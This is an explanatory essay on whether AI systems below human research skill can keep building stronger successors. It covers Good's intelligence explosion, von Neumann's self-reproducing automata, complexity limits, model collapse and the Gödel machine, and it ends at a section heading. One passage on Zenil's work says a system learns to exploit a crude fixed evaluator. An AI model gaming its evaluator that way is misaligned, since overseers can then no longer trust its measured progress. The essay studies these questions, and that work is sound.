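# Whether Below-Human AI Systems Can Sustain Open-Ended Improvement of Their Successors

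## What it would mean for a weaker AI to keep building stronger ones

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better AI system, which builds a better one in turn, with each gain also increasing the ability to make the next. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s and remained speculation for decades. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that current systems program, do mathematics and work coherently over long periods well enough to make recursive self-improvement plausible, and that AI companies have begun to pursue it. Nobody knows how capable the first system in such a line has to be. It may have to outdo the best human researchers, or a system that falls short of them may be able to build a slightly better successor, which builds another, without the line's capabilities ever reaching a plateau.

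### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic argument comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. In a lecture at IBM, which the company printed the following year, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, imagined a machine that was simply "good enough". Its owners could put it to work designing an even better machine, and an "explosion" would follow. Good did not say how good was good enough, but guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". The world would then pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. (The mathematician John von Neumann also argued for a critical size, the subject of the next section.)

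Good's guess now looks wrong. AI systems became useful for a lot of work while still lacking some of the skills of a good researcher, and the transition he expected to be brief has already lasted years.

Six years after the IBM printing, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) replaced "good enough" with a definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any engineer. Good concluded that it could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He left unstated the step that if human engineers could build the ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to build a better one.

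Good thus picked a starting point that makes the first step easy. His argument gives a sufficient condition for starting the process, but leaves open whether a lesser machine would fail. It also needs a further premise to get from one step to many. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one, the "proportionality thesis," which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation (recounted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). If the thesis is true, a system that can produce one slightly better successor starts a line that ends in superintelligence. This induction works from any starting level at which the thesis holds.

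Yampolskiy thought that the minimum intelligence needed to start the process was unknown, guessed that it was around human level, and would not rule out something lower. His survey also mentions a writer who held that only a superhuman machine could start it, and an argument that even human level is too low, because people have access to their own source code, DNA, and still cannot work out how it produces their intelligence. That argument has less force against today's AI, because engineers train better networks without understanding how the existing ones work. They change the data, the code and the scale, and measure what happens. Good made a similar point in 1959 when he remarked that one might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it.

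### Why forecasts depend on the starting level

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), breaks the recent growth of AI into three factors. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplied together and rounded down, these factors mean that "effective compute" grows exponentially, increasing tenfold each year.

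AI that speeds up AI research would raise the growth factor itself. Growth could then become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the quantity that grows. Mathematically, such a curve reaches infinity in a finite time, but real systems run into frictions long before that, and growth slows into an S-curve. Genewein and colleagues write that the point at which frictions will set in for automated AI research is unknown. When growth starts to accelerate depends on how capable an AI must be to set off the feedback. If it takes a superhuman researcher, a forecaster can extend the old trend until such a system arrives. If a weaker system is enough, the trend may already be bending upwards.

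Whether weaker AI systems can keep building stronger ones matters to governments. In January 2026, the Georgetown research centre CSET reported on an expert workshop and called increasingly automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise, though participants disagreed about its speed and impact. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (November 2026) that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what systems can do and to test safeguards. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

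### Once, repeatedly, indefinitely

People use the phrase "self-improving AI" for claims of very different strength:

- A system can improve its successor once.
- A system and its successors can do so repeatedly, with people helping.
- A system and its successors can do so indefinitely, with nobody helping.

AI has already made individual improvements to the technology used to build it. Genewein and colleagues cite a system that evolved faster algorithms for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in a neural network, and improved the circuits of production chips.

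AI companies now improve their models repeatedly with a mix of AI and human work. According to the AI Security Institute, agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Yampolskiy classed such mixed teams as a hybrid or "indirect" kind of recursive improvement, and in 2015 hesitated to call it self-improvement because the scientists involved were not improving themselves. When a mixed team produces a better model, observers also cannot tell from the result alone how much the AI contributed, or whether progress would have stalled without the people.

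No published research has demonstrated that AI systems can keep improving indefinitely without people. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted them by who or what validates each change: a person who reviews it, an automatic signal whose results people audit, or the system alone. In nearly all the work, people at least audited the results. In a second survey, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. Both findings are limited to published research and, as Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders can see only what the leading companies choose to publish.

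People define "recursive self-improvement" differently, which adds to the confusion. The AI Security Institute says that people often reserve the term for full automation, whereas Conitzer's description, in which one AI designs a better one and so on, leaves room for human helpers. The critic Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. Yampolskiy had already noted that if a system replaces most of its own code, little remains for the word to refer to. He proposed thinking of the system as creating a different system that is better at the same goals, which is what the word "successor" conveys.

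### Below human at what?

Real AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, unlike Good's ultraintelligent machine, which would surpass everyone at everything. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, and one that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Chen and colleagues nevertheless identify deciding which research problems matter as the bottleneck that keeps people involved.

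From here on, "below human" therefore describes a system that is worse than skilled human researchers at one or more of the skills needed to build its successor, even if it is far better at others. A program that is better at proving theorems than any mathematician but chooses poor experiments counts as below human.

Good expected roughly this division of labour. Until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, he thought the best intellectual work would come from people and machines working closely together, with the machine contributing more speed and accuracy and the person more imagination. But he also observed that much of the imagination in chess reduces to routine, since what takes imagination for an amateur is routine for a master. If the same is true of research judgement, which is uncertain, training could erode the remaining human advantage.

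A weak skill also need not stop AI systems from building stronger successors if something else makes up for it. People can fill the gap, and so can many attempts, if there is a reliable way to pick out the good ones. Yampolskiy describes one extreme, a search through every possible program up to some length for one that provably does better. It will find an improvement if one exists, but no computer could finish the search. At the other extreme, a system with some scientific competence engineers and tests its own replacement. Language models that propose and test many informed guesses fall somewhere between.

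### How developers make and improve a language model

Most of these systems are large language models. A glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center describes these as models that learn from large bodies of text, typically by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Such a model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, a program feeds text through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The online guide *Understanding AI* compares this to a loop with a small adjustment on each pass. Researchers track pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

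Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, something scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

That "something" is an evaluator, which can be a proof checker, a set of software tests, another trained model or a person. Improvement has no meaning without one. Yampolskiy gives the example of two programs, one better at chess and the other at poker. Neither is the better program until somebody decides what to measure. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers, which come with guarantees, down to a model's assessment of its own work, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the evaluator is stronger.

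An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Its scaffold, which many papers call a harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code that make this possible. An agent can edit its own scaffold as text while the weights stay fixed. Changing the weights takes a training run, which needs data and hardware. Either change counts as building a successor, but a better scaffold around an unchanged model leaves the model's own limits in place.

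### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels at which a program can change itself. Self-modification changes the code without making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Weak self-improvement tunes a program for its task while the basic method stays much the same. Strong, or recursive, self-improvement can replace the method altogether, more than once, and each version is better than the last at producing its successor. On this account, inventing a faster kind of memory could qualify, but buying more memory does not, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself.

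A compiler, a program that turns human-written code into machine instructions, illustrates the weak level. An optimising compiler can make itself faster by compiling its own source code. Yampolskiy's illustrative figures are a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The gains stop because the compiler, though faster, still has only the same optimisations to apply.

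For the strong level, Yampolskiy reports a theory that returns do not diminish and that gains grow over time. This is a stricter standard than open-ended improvement, which only requires new and useful changes to continue with no fixed end point. Each successor may be a better researcher than the last and still make a smaller gain, because its predecessors already made the easy improvements.

### When shrinking gains lead to a plateau

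Suppose a system scores 100 on a scale with no maximum, and its first successor scores 110. Later scores depend on how the size of the gain changes from one generation to the next.

| Rule for each gain | Score after 2 gains | After 5 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the one before (10, 5, 2.5, ...) | 115 | 119.4 | 119.98 | just under 120 |
| 10 divided by its place in line (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, ...) | 115 | 122.8 | 129.3 | 151.9 |
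| Always 10 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 1,100 |
| A tenth larger than the one before (10, 11, 12.1, ...) | 121 | 161.1 | 259.4 | about 1.4 million |

If each gain is half the previous one, the gains add up to 10 / (1 − ½) = 20, so the score reaches a true plateau, approaching 120 but never passing it. If the gains are equal, the score rises in a straight line. If each gain is a tenth larger than the previous one, the score after n generations is 100 × 1.1ⁿ. Every successor is then 10% better than its parent, which is a numerical version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

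In the second row, the gains shrink towards zero, yet the score has no limit. The ten gains from the eleventh to the twentieth are each at least half a point, so together they add at least 5 points. The next twenty are each at least a quarter of a point, so they also add at least 5. Every further doubling of the number of generations does the same, so the score eventually passes any given figure, although reaching 200 takes more than 12,000 generations.

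So shrinking gains do not prove a plateau. Improvement levels off only if the gains shrink fast enough, and a short experiment may not show whether they do. The top two rows of the table are identical after two gains and differ by 3.4 points after five, a gap that noise in a benchmark could easily hide. Scores on a real test can also level off while systems keep improving, because no score can exceed 100%.

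The table shows progress by generation, but forecasters care about years. Suppose every gain is 10 points, the first takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All the generations then fit inside two years, however many there are, and the straight line becomes the runaway curve that Genewein and colleagues describe, until it reaches physical limits. If each gain is instead half the previous one, the same speed-up only brings the system close to 120 sooner. Growth models replace these invented rules with estimates of the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

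## Von Neumann's minimum complexity for machines that build machines

A line of improving successors can start only if a machine can build something more capable than itself. In the 1940s there was reason to doubt that any machine could. John von Neumann, who helped design the first electronic computers, addressed this problem in lectures in 1948 and 1949. After he died in 1957, his former colleague Arthur Burks edited the work for publication as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). In this literature, an automaton is any machine that follows fixed rules, whether it has been built or exists only on paper.

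According to *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the early history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann wanted machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get them.

### Two obvious conclusions that contradict each other

A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. More generally, if automaton A builds automaton B, then A must apparently contain a full description of B and rules for assembling it. So A would have to be more complicated than B, and complexity should fall with every generation.

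Living things suggest the opposite, because they reproduce and today's organisms descend from far simpler ones. Von Neumann found it inconceivable that those ancestors contained any description of the plants and animals that came after them.

Von Neumann used the word "complication" for what falls in one case and rises in the other, and described it as "the potentiality to do things". He meant how involved an object's purposeful operations are, not how involved the object itself is. A scrapheap may have more parts than a lathe, but it has no purposeful operations. He admitted that the concept was vague and that nobody knew how to measure it, so he used the number of parts as a rough standard.

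Von Neumann answered the puzzle by proposing a critical size, which later writers call the complexity threshold. An automaton below this size can build only simpler automata, while one above it can build others at least as complex as itself, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that an automaton made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the threshold, though he said he had no good estimate. Good's 1959 lecture also linked a critical size to an explosion, but Good was talking about intelligence, which von Neumann's machine does not have.

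### The construction

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container with an unlimited supply of loose parts. In one version there were eight kinds: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a device that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart. Each part must be less capable than a whole organism, because otherwise the parts would already do what the theory is meant to explain.

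The machine has three components:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine X and builds X out of loose parts. The description, written φ(X), is a chain of girders that works like punched tape.
- The copier, B, takes any description and produces two copies of it, without interpreting what it says.
- The controller, C, runs the other two in order. It has B copy the description, has A build X while using up one copy, ties the remaining copy to X, and cuts the pair loose.

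Give this machine φ(X), and it produces X with φ(X) attached. Nothing has yet broken the rule that complexity falls, because the description of X is as complex as X. But X can be any machine, including A + B + C itself. In that case

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C),

and the machine has reproduced. In this plain version the parent gives away its only description. If B makes three copies instead of two, the parent keeps one and can reproduce again.

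The argument avoids circularity because Von Neumann specified A, B and C to work for every X before choosing an X that contained them. It also avoids an infinite regress because the tape describes only the offspring's body. A tape that described the whole offspring, tape included, would need to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. The machine instead uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of marks to copy.

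Living cells do the same with DNA. They follow its instructions to make proteins, and copy it without interpreting it when they divide. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, point out that von Neumann worked out this logic before biologists discovered the structure of DNA in 1953.

### Why changes to the description accumulate

If the machine A + B + C holds the description φ(A + B + C + D), where D is any further device, it builds A + B + C + D. The offspring's body is more complex than its parent's, but all the extra complexity was already on the tape. Later generations can therefore keep getting more complex only if the tape changes.

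Von Neumann therefore asked what happens when one element of A + B + C + D, or of its description, changes at random.

| Where the change falls | Usual result |
|---|---|
| In the body, in A, B or C | The machine fails to reproduce properly |
| In the description, where it specifies A, B or C | The machine has offspring, but they are sterile |
| In the description, where it specifies D | The offspring have an altered device, D′, and pass it on |

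Offspring inherit only changes to the tape. A follows the altered instructions and B copies them, so a change reaches every later generation. Damage to D in the parent's body would not reach the offspring, because A builds from the tape alone.

The same constructor can also build more complex machines. It can follow any description, so a longer tape that specifies a more elaborate D needs no new constructor. *From Idea to Reality* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought that biology had confirmed this. In his view, more complex organisms can evolve through changes and additions to the genetic instructions, without changes to the basic biochemical machinery.

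### Copying is easy, and evolving is harder

Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, argued in 2000 that von Neumann's achievement was to show how complexity can grow through evolution, and that the many accounts presenting his construction as a recipe for self-copying miss the point. Von Neumann's own lectures support this reading. He observed that growing crystals reproduce by any naive definition, and ruled them out by requiring that a self-reproducing machine be capable of inheritable mutation. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, likewise interprets his work as a search for the point beyond which self-reproducing machines can become more complex.

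Sayama and Nehaniv split von Neumann's problem into two questions: how a machine can produce something at least as complex as itself, and how complexity can rise over many generations. In their view, he answered the first explicitly but the second only in principle, since he never gave a working example.

Von Neumann began a detailed design for a cellular automaton, a grid of squares in which each square has one of a fixed set of states (29 in his version) and changes according to the states of its neighbours. A 1955 estimate was that one machine with its tape would fill about 200,000 squares. No computer of the time could run it, and the first implementation, with some simplifications, did not appear until 1995.

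By then, Langton (1984) had already described a much smaller self-copying machine in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*. The pattern fits into 10 by 15 squares and produces an exact duplicate in 151 time steps. It is a square ring with an arm sticking out, and eight signals circulate inside it. Six signals each lengthen the arm by one square, and the other two turn it left. When a signal passes the junction between ring and arm, it splits into two copies. One continues around the ring, and the other runs down the arm and takes effect at the tip. Each full circuit of the signals builds one side and one corner of a new ring, so four circuits close the square. The signals then fill the new ring and the connection breaks. Like von Neumann's tape, the signals serve both as instructions and as data to copy.

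So the minimum for self-copying is far below millions of parts. Langton concluded that universal construction, the ability to build any machine from its description, is enough for self-reproduction but not necessary. He added that requiring it would rule out every living organism, since nobody has shown that any of them can do it. Organisms have also become more complex, which suggests that growing complexity doesn't require universal construction either.

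Langton made his loop small by rewriting the rules of the grid so that each signal did more by itself, which moved part of the work from the machine into its surroundings. However, the signals could no longer direct the building of arbitrary machines. The loops also make only exact copies. A colony spreads as a fringe of reproducing loops around a core of dead ones, all with the same design. Sayama and Nehaniv conclude that Langton's loop fails von Neumann's test because it cannot pass on a mutation. Loops that did evolve, by variation and natural selection, followed in 1999.

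Langton's result is compatible with von Neumann's idea of a threshold if the threshold is for evolvability. It also shows that a minimum number of parts means little without specifying what the parts and the environment do on their own. Any minimum for AI has the same weakness, because a model that writes training code relies on chips, data and software libraries that others supply, much as von Neumann's machine relied on parts floating past.

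### What a machine without intelligence can establish

The constructor follows instructions, the copier duplicates marks, and the controller switches the other two on and off, all without understanding anything. A machine is therefore above the threshold if it has the right components in the right arrangement, however unintelligent those components are.

This removes one argument against below-human AI. No general principle prevents a system from giving rise to something more capable than itself, so a system does not have to match the best human researchers before it can have a better successor. A builder also does not need to contain a full description of what it builds. Von Neumann suggested that a gene may contain only "a few cues for a few alternatives", because it acts inside an organism that supplies the rest. Similarly, the program that trains a language model is far simpler than the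 finished model, which gets most of its content from the training data.

But the construction shows only that improvement is possible. Most random changes to the machine are fatal or sterilising, and nothing in A, B or C favours a useful D′ over a useless one. Selecting the useful ones requires an evaluator, a role that survival fills in nature. Sayama and Nehaniv note that von Neumann's own cellular machine could not evolve at all, because its world contained no source of variation. They regard inheritable mutation as necessary for complexity to evolve, but stress that it may lead to no growth in complexity, or even to no evolution. The design also leaves out fuel and repair, and it sets no minimum speed, so it is compatible with improvement that takes a billion years.

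### A threshold for language models

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a counterpart to von Neumann's threshold for today's AI. They observe that when language models try to improve themselves without outside help, the gains usually stop after a few rounds, and they attribute this to the models' lack of a usable description of themselves. They replace self-reproduction with introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct faults. They suggest that improvement can continue above some critical level of this ability, but that below it errors accumulate and progress stalls.

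They build the formal part on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. The easiest way into it is a quine, a program that prints its own text. Here is one in the programming language Python:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text in quotation marks is a template, which the program stores as c. In it, %r marks a gap, and %% becomes a single % when the program fills the gap. The last instruction fills the gap with the template itself, including the quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the line above. The program does this without reading its own file. Like von Neumann's machine, it carries an incomplete description of itself and uses it twice.

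Kleene's second recursion theorem extends the trick from printing to any computation. Let f be a procedure that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns the text of a program. Then some program e behaves exactly like f(e). If f(x) is "a program that prints x", e is a quine.

The proof is short:

1. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text, treats the output as a new program, and runs that.
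2. Let v be the program that takes any text u and computes f(d(u)).
3. Set e = d(v). By step 1, e runs v on v's own text. By step 2, the output is f(d(v)), which is f(e). Then e runs that output, so e behaves like f(e).

A programmer can always write a program as though it had access to its own source code. Zhang and colleagues use this to specify a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the simulation, and outputs a modified version of itself. The limit ensures that the simulation ends. If the modified version has the same structure, it can repeat the process, producing a line of successors.

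### What they prove and what they conjecture

Their first main result is that such a program can reach any other program in a finite number of self-modifications, and that it can change any part of its code, including the part that makes the changes. In the proof, the program tries every possible text in order of length, with an evaluator that accepts everything, which amounts to the exhaustive search that Yampolskiy described. The theorem therefore shows that the program can reach a better successor, but it gives no practical way to find one.

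The second result is the converse. Suppose a self-contained program, one that nobody supplies with its own code, can compute and carry out any edit to any part of itself while leaving the rest unchanged. To leave the rest unchanged, it must be able to write the rest out, so it must be able to produce its entire text. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as only one of its parts, so the program must store a description of its body together with machinery to expand it, as a quine does.

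This is sound, but it depends mostly on the word "any". A system that could rewrite only nine tenths of itself would fall outside the theorem, and so would a system that trained a new network from scratch without knowing what was in the old one. Either system might still produce a better successor.

The threshold is still a conjecture, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They say that meeting it would not guarantee rising performance, which also depends on the evaluator and on how the system chooses its changes. They prove that their scheme can reproduce the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. This result, too, concerns idealised programs. The link to language models is a loose analogy. Von Neumann's tape lists the steps for assembling a machine, while Zhang and colleagues want a description from which a system can predict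 how it will behave, what errors it will make, and what a change would do.

Their treatment of chance also conflicts with von Neumann's. They class random mutation as a way of staying below the threshold because the system does not compute the change. But von Neumann's machines were to become more complex through random changes to the tape, most of them harmful. Blind variation and selection produced human beings from organisms with no model of themselves, so introspection cannot be a general requirement for open-ended improvement, though it may make improvement faster.

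### Why they place current models below the threshold

Zhang and colleagues judge that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning scattered and approximate self-knowledge. They give three structural reasons.

A model is not known to have access to its own weights, which are orders of magnitude too large to fit in its context window. An agent may edit its scaffold, but the scaffold is only part of the system.

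The second reason is depth. To produce one token, a model passes information through a fixed number of layers, which is too few steps for it to simulate a process as long as its own operation. Writing out its reasoning gives it more steps, but it then works on its own text rather than on a model of its weights.

Finally, a model's statements about itself may only repeat what people and other AI systems wrote in its training data. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments with conflicting results. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour in new cases better than a second model trained on that behaviour did, which suggests some privileged access to itself. In another, covering 21 models, a model's statements about grammar matched its own internal probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict.

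These findings make it reasonable to say that nobody has shown complete introspection in a language model, but they do not show that its absence causes self-improvement to stall. Zhang and colleagues name another possible cause, the decay that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models, and say it would affect even a system with perfect self-knowledge. A weak evaluator could also cause the same plateau. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary introspection while holding the data and the evaluator fixed, and Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment.

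### The laboratory already holds the description

Another, simpler objection is that even if a model can't read its own weights, the company that trained it has them on disk, along with the training code. Engineers can copy the files exactly, run the copy on test tasks, score the results, and train a changed version. Together, these steps supply everything in the formal scheme (the full text, a limited simulation, an evaluator and a way to modify) without requiring the model to inspect itself.

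Zhang and colleagues anticipate this. They accept that if an operator gives a system its own code or weights, the system no longer needs the internal structure that their theorem requires. They reply that the improvement is then not autonomous, because the system depends on outside support.

That reply holds for a single model but is weaker for a company's whole research operation. If agents can read and write the files, start training runs and launch tests, the models, files and computers form a system that contains its own description, even though no single model does. Von Neumann drew his boundary the same way. His constructor has to read the description from the tape, and only the machine and tape together can reproduce.

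An agent with access to the files still has to work out which change to make. It could overwrite any number in the weights, but almost every such edit would be useless or harmful. Like a human engineer, however, it can train many versions and measure which is best, so it needs an experimenter's skill in choosing changes worth testing and recognising real improvements.

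## Proofs about what a program can improve in itself

Von Neumann's machines become more complex only when something changes the tape. A program running alone in a sealed computer gets no changes from outside, and information theory limits the complexity of anything it can write, including its successors. Other theorems limit what a program can prove about its successors and how far it can trust them. Most of this mathematics is beyond dispute, so its relevance to AI depends on whether real systems meet its assumptions.

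### The limit on complexity

The measure comes from the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than a million bits, so its complexity is close to a million. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

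Take a program p that receives no input and uses no randomness, and let x be what it has written after t steps. Then

K(x) ≤ |p| + K(t) + c,

where |p| is the length of p in bits and c is a constant that depends on neither p nor t. To prove this, it is enough to describe one program that prints x. That program contains p, the number t, and the instruction "run p for t steps and print what it has written". These three items take up |p|, K(t) and c bits.

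The argument also works with generations in place of steps. Any number up to a billion takes at most about 41 bits to specify, which is about five characters of text. So if a sealed program writes a successor, which writes another, and so on, the billionth successor's complexity exceeds the first program's by at most about 41 bits plus the constant.

### Why complexity is not capability

Better programs don't have to be more complex, so this doesn't rule out open-ended improvement. A short program, which has low complexity by definition, can play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game, though it would take far longer than the age of the universe to run. Conversely, a disk full of random noise is useless as a program but about as complex as anything that fits on it, because fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by even ten bits.

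Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the game-playing system AlphaZero to show that Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of learning. AlphaZero studied no human games. Its rules and training algorithm are both simple to describe, so the trained network has low Kolmogorov complexity, yet it plays at a superhuman level. During training, AlphaZero worked out consequences of the rules that nobody could have found by exhaustive search, and stored them in a form that is quick to use.

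Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, "epiplexity", for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Computation can increase it. In the Game of Life, for example, a cellular automaton with simple rules produces patterns that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but a limited one does better by learning the patterns, and so learns more than is written in the rules. The extra structure isn't guaranteed to be useful for any particular task.

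One ability, universal prediction, requires a complex program. Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a program able to learn to predict the next bit of every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. For any predictor, a short program can run it and always write the opposite of the bit it predicts. The resulting sequence defeats the predictor at every step and is hardly more complex than the predictor.

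A sealed line of successors therefore cannot keep becoming more universal in this sense. But Legg also showed that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself, such as a long random string followed by zeros forever. A successor needs to do well on the tasks it will meet, whereas the sequences in the proof are constructed only to defeat a particular predictor.

The limit also rises when the program reads outside data d, becoming |p| + K(d) + K(t) + c. A trillion bytes of training text can raise it by up to eight trillion bits. Experimental results and coin tosses also count as data, although random bits add complexity without adding skill until something selects the useful ones.

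### Zenil's argument about language models

Hector Zenil's *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a more specific argument about language models that learn from their own output. Each generation of the model trains on a mixture of data, with a share α from the real world and the rest from the previous generation. Zenil assumes that α must shrink towards zero, because a system that improves itself autonomously must eventually rely on its own output. He also assumes that training only makes the model imitate a finite sample of the mixture.

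The first of two problems is a loss of diversity. If a model produces some item on average once in every N outputs, a sample of N outputs will miss it about 37% of the time, and a model that only imitates that sample cannot recover it. In the simplest case, where each model copies the frequencies in N samples from its parent, the probability that two random outputs differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 1,000 samples, it halves in about 690 generations.

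The second is drift. Every round of training introduces a small error. Without outside data to correct the model, these errors accumulate as a random walk, and its average output drifts away from the truth.

The original version of the paper concluded that collapse is inevitable if the share of outside data shrinks to zero, but a revised version corrects this. If sampling noise is left out, each generation multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α, where α is that generation's share of outside data. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1/(n + 1) of the original error remains after n generations, so the error shrinks to zero even though the share does too. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the original error never goes away. In this simple model, the error vanishes only if the sum of the shares grows without limit.

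The assumption of pure imitation is a bigger weakness, because developers also use reinforcement learning, which favours outputs that score well. Zenil allowed for this from the start in formal, executable environments such as games. Elsewhere, he argued, the evaluator is either a trained model, which can degrade, or a crude fixed measure, which the system will learn to exploit. The revised paper also accepts proof checkers, trusted speed tests and measurements of the physical world as real signals of improvement. It describes the frontier systems Fable and Astra as no longer purely statistical language models.

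The paper includes a small experiment on hidden programs that generate strings of bits. Three search procedures each started with the first eight bits of each of 48 such strings and then ran for 14 cycles. The first added its own predictions to its evidence. The second received one true bit per cycle at a random position, and the third received one at the position where the best candidate programs disagreed most.

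| Source of new evidence | Accuracy on later bits | Hidden programs identified |
|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 54% | 2% |
| True bits at random positions | 99% | 88% |
| True bits at chosen positions | 100% | 100% |

All three procedures agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency was no sign of progress. The size of the gap is unsurprising, since two of the procedures were receiving pieces of the answer. The difference between those two is more interesting. Choosing which bit to ask for cut the average time to identify the program from about seven cycles to five, so a better experimenter learns more from the same access to the world.

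Another experiment in the paper suggests that a system can improve without new data. A search procedure considered longer and longer programs while the evidence stayed fixed at 16 bits. At the largest budget, averaging the predictions of every program that fitted the evidence gave 75% accuracy on later bits. A small neural network trained on the same 16 bits reached 54%, so it had missed some of the information they contained.

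A language model that judges another may provide less independent evidence than it appears to. Zenil's paper compared 26 language models as predictors of digit sequences, and their departures from an ideal predictor correlated at 0.47 within model families and 0.29 across them. The comparison was exploratory, and part of the correlation may come from the method. If the correlation holds up, a judge from another family would still share some of the errors of the model it is judging.

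### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

If a self-improving program could prove that each change was an improvement, a bad evaluator would not be a problem. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a theoretical design for such a program. The program starts with any problem-solving method, however poor, and a routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the computer it runs on, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome.

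The search routine looks for a rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite now would have higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace anything in the software, including the search routine.

Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. This holds even though the machine has examined only one rewrite, because leaving the program as it is means continuing to search, and the utility of continuing includes every better rewrite the search might find later. If continuing had higher utility, the machine could not have proved that switching now was better.

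A weak builder can start the process under this design, because the theorem requires no minimum skill of the initial problem solver. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must skip improvements that it cannot prove are beneficial. It also misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find with its limited time and memory.

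The time the search takes is a more practical obstacle. The machine tests short programs that generate proofs, and gives each one a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program 30 instructions long gets a share of 1 in 10³⁰. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need over 30,000 years to give it a single step. Schmidhuber's search is optimal only in how its running time grows with the difficulty of the problem, so it can still be slowed by constant factors this large. The machine can in principle rewrite the search to reduce them, but only after the existing search finds a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

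Proofs are also hard to find because most improvements to AI depend on facts that nobody can write down as axioms. A programmer can sometimes prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, but to prove that a new training method will produce a better language model, the machine would need axioms about human language, the training data and the model's users. Schmidhuber lets his machine record observations as theorems, noting that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. However, past results don't prove anything about future ones without an axiom that connects them.

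### Why no procedure can recognise every improvement

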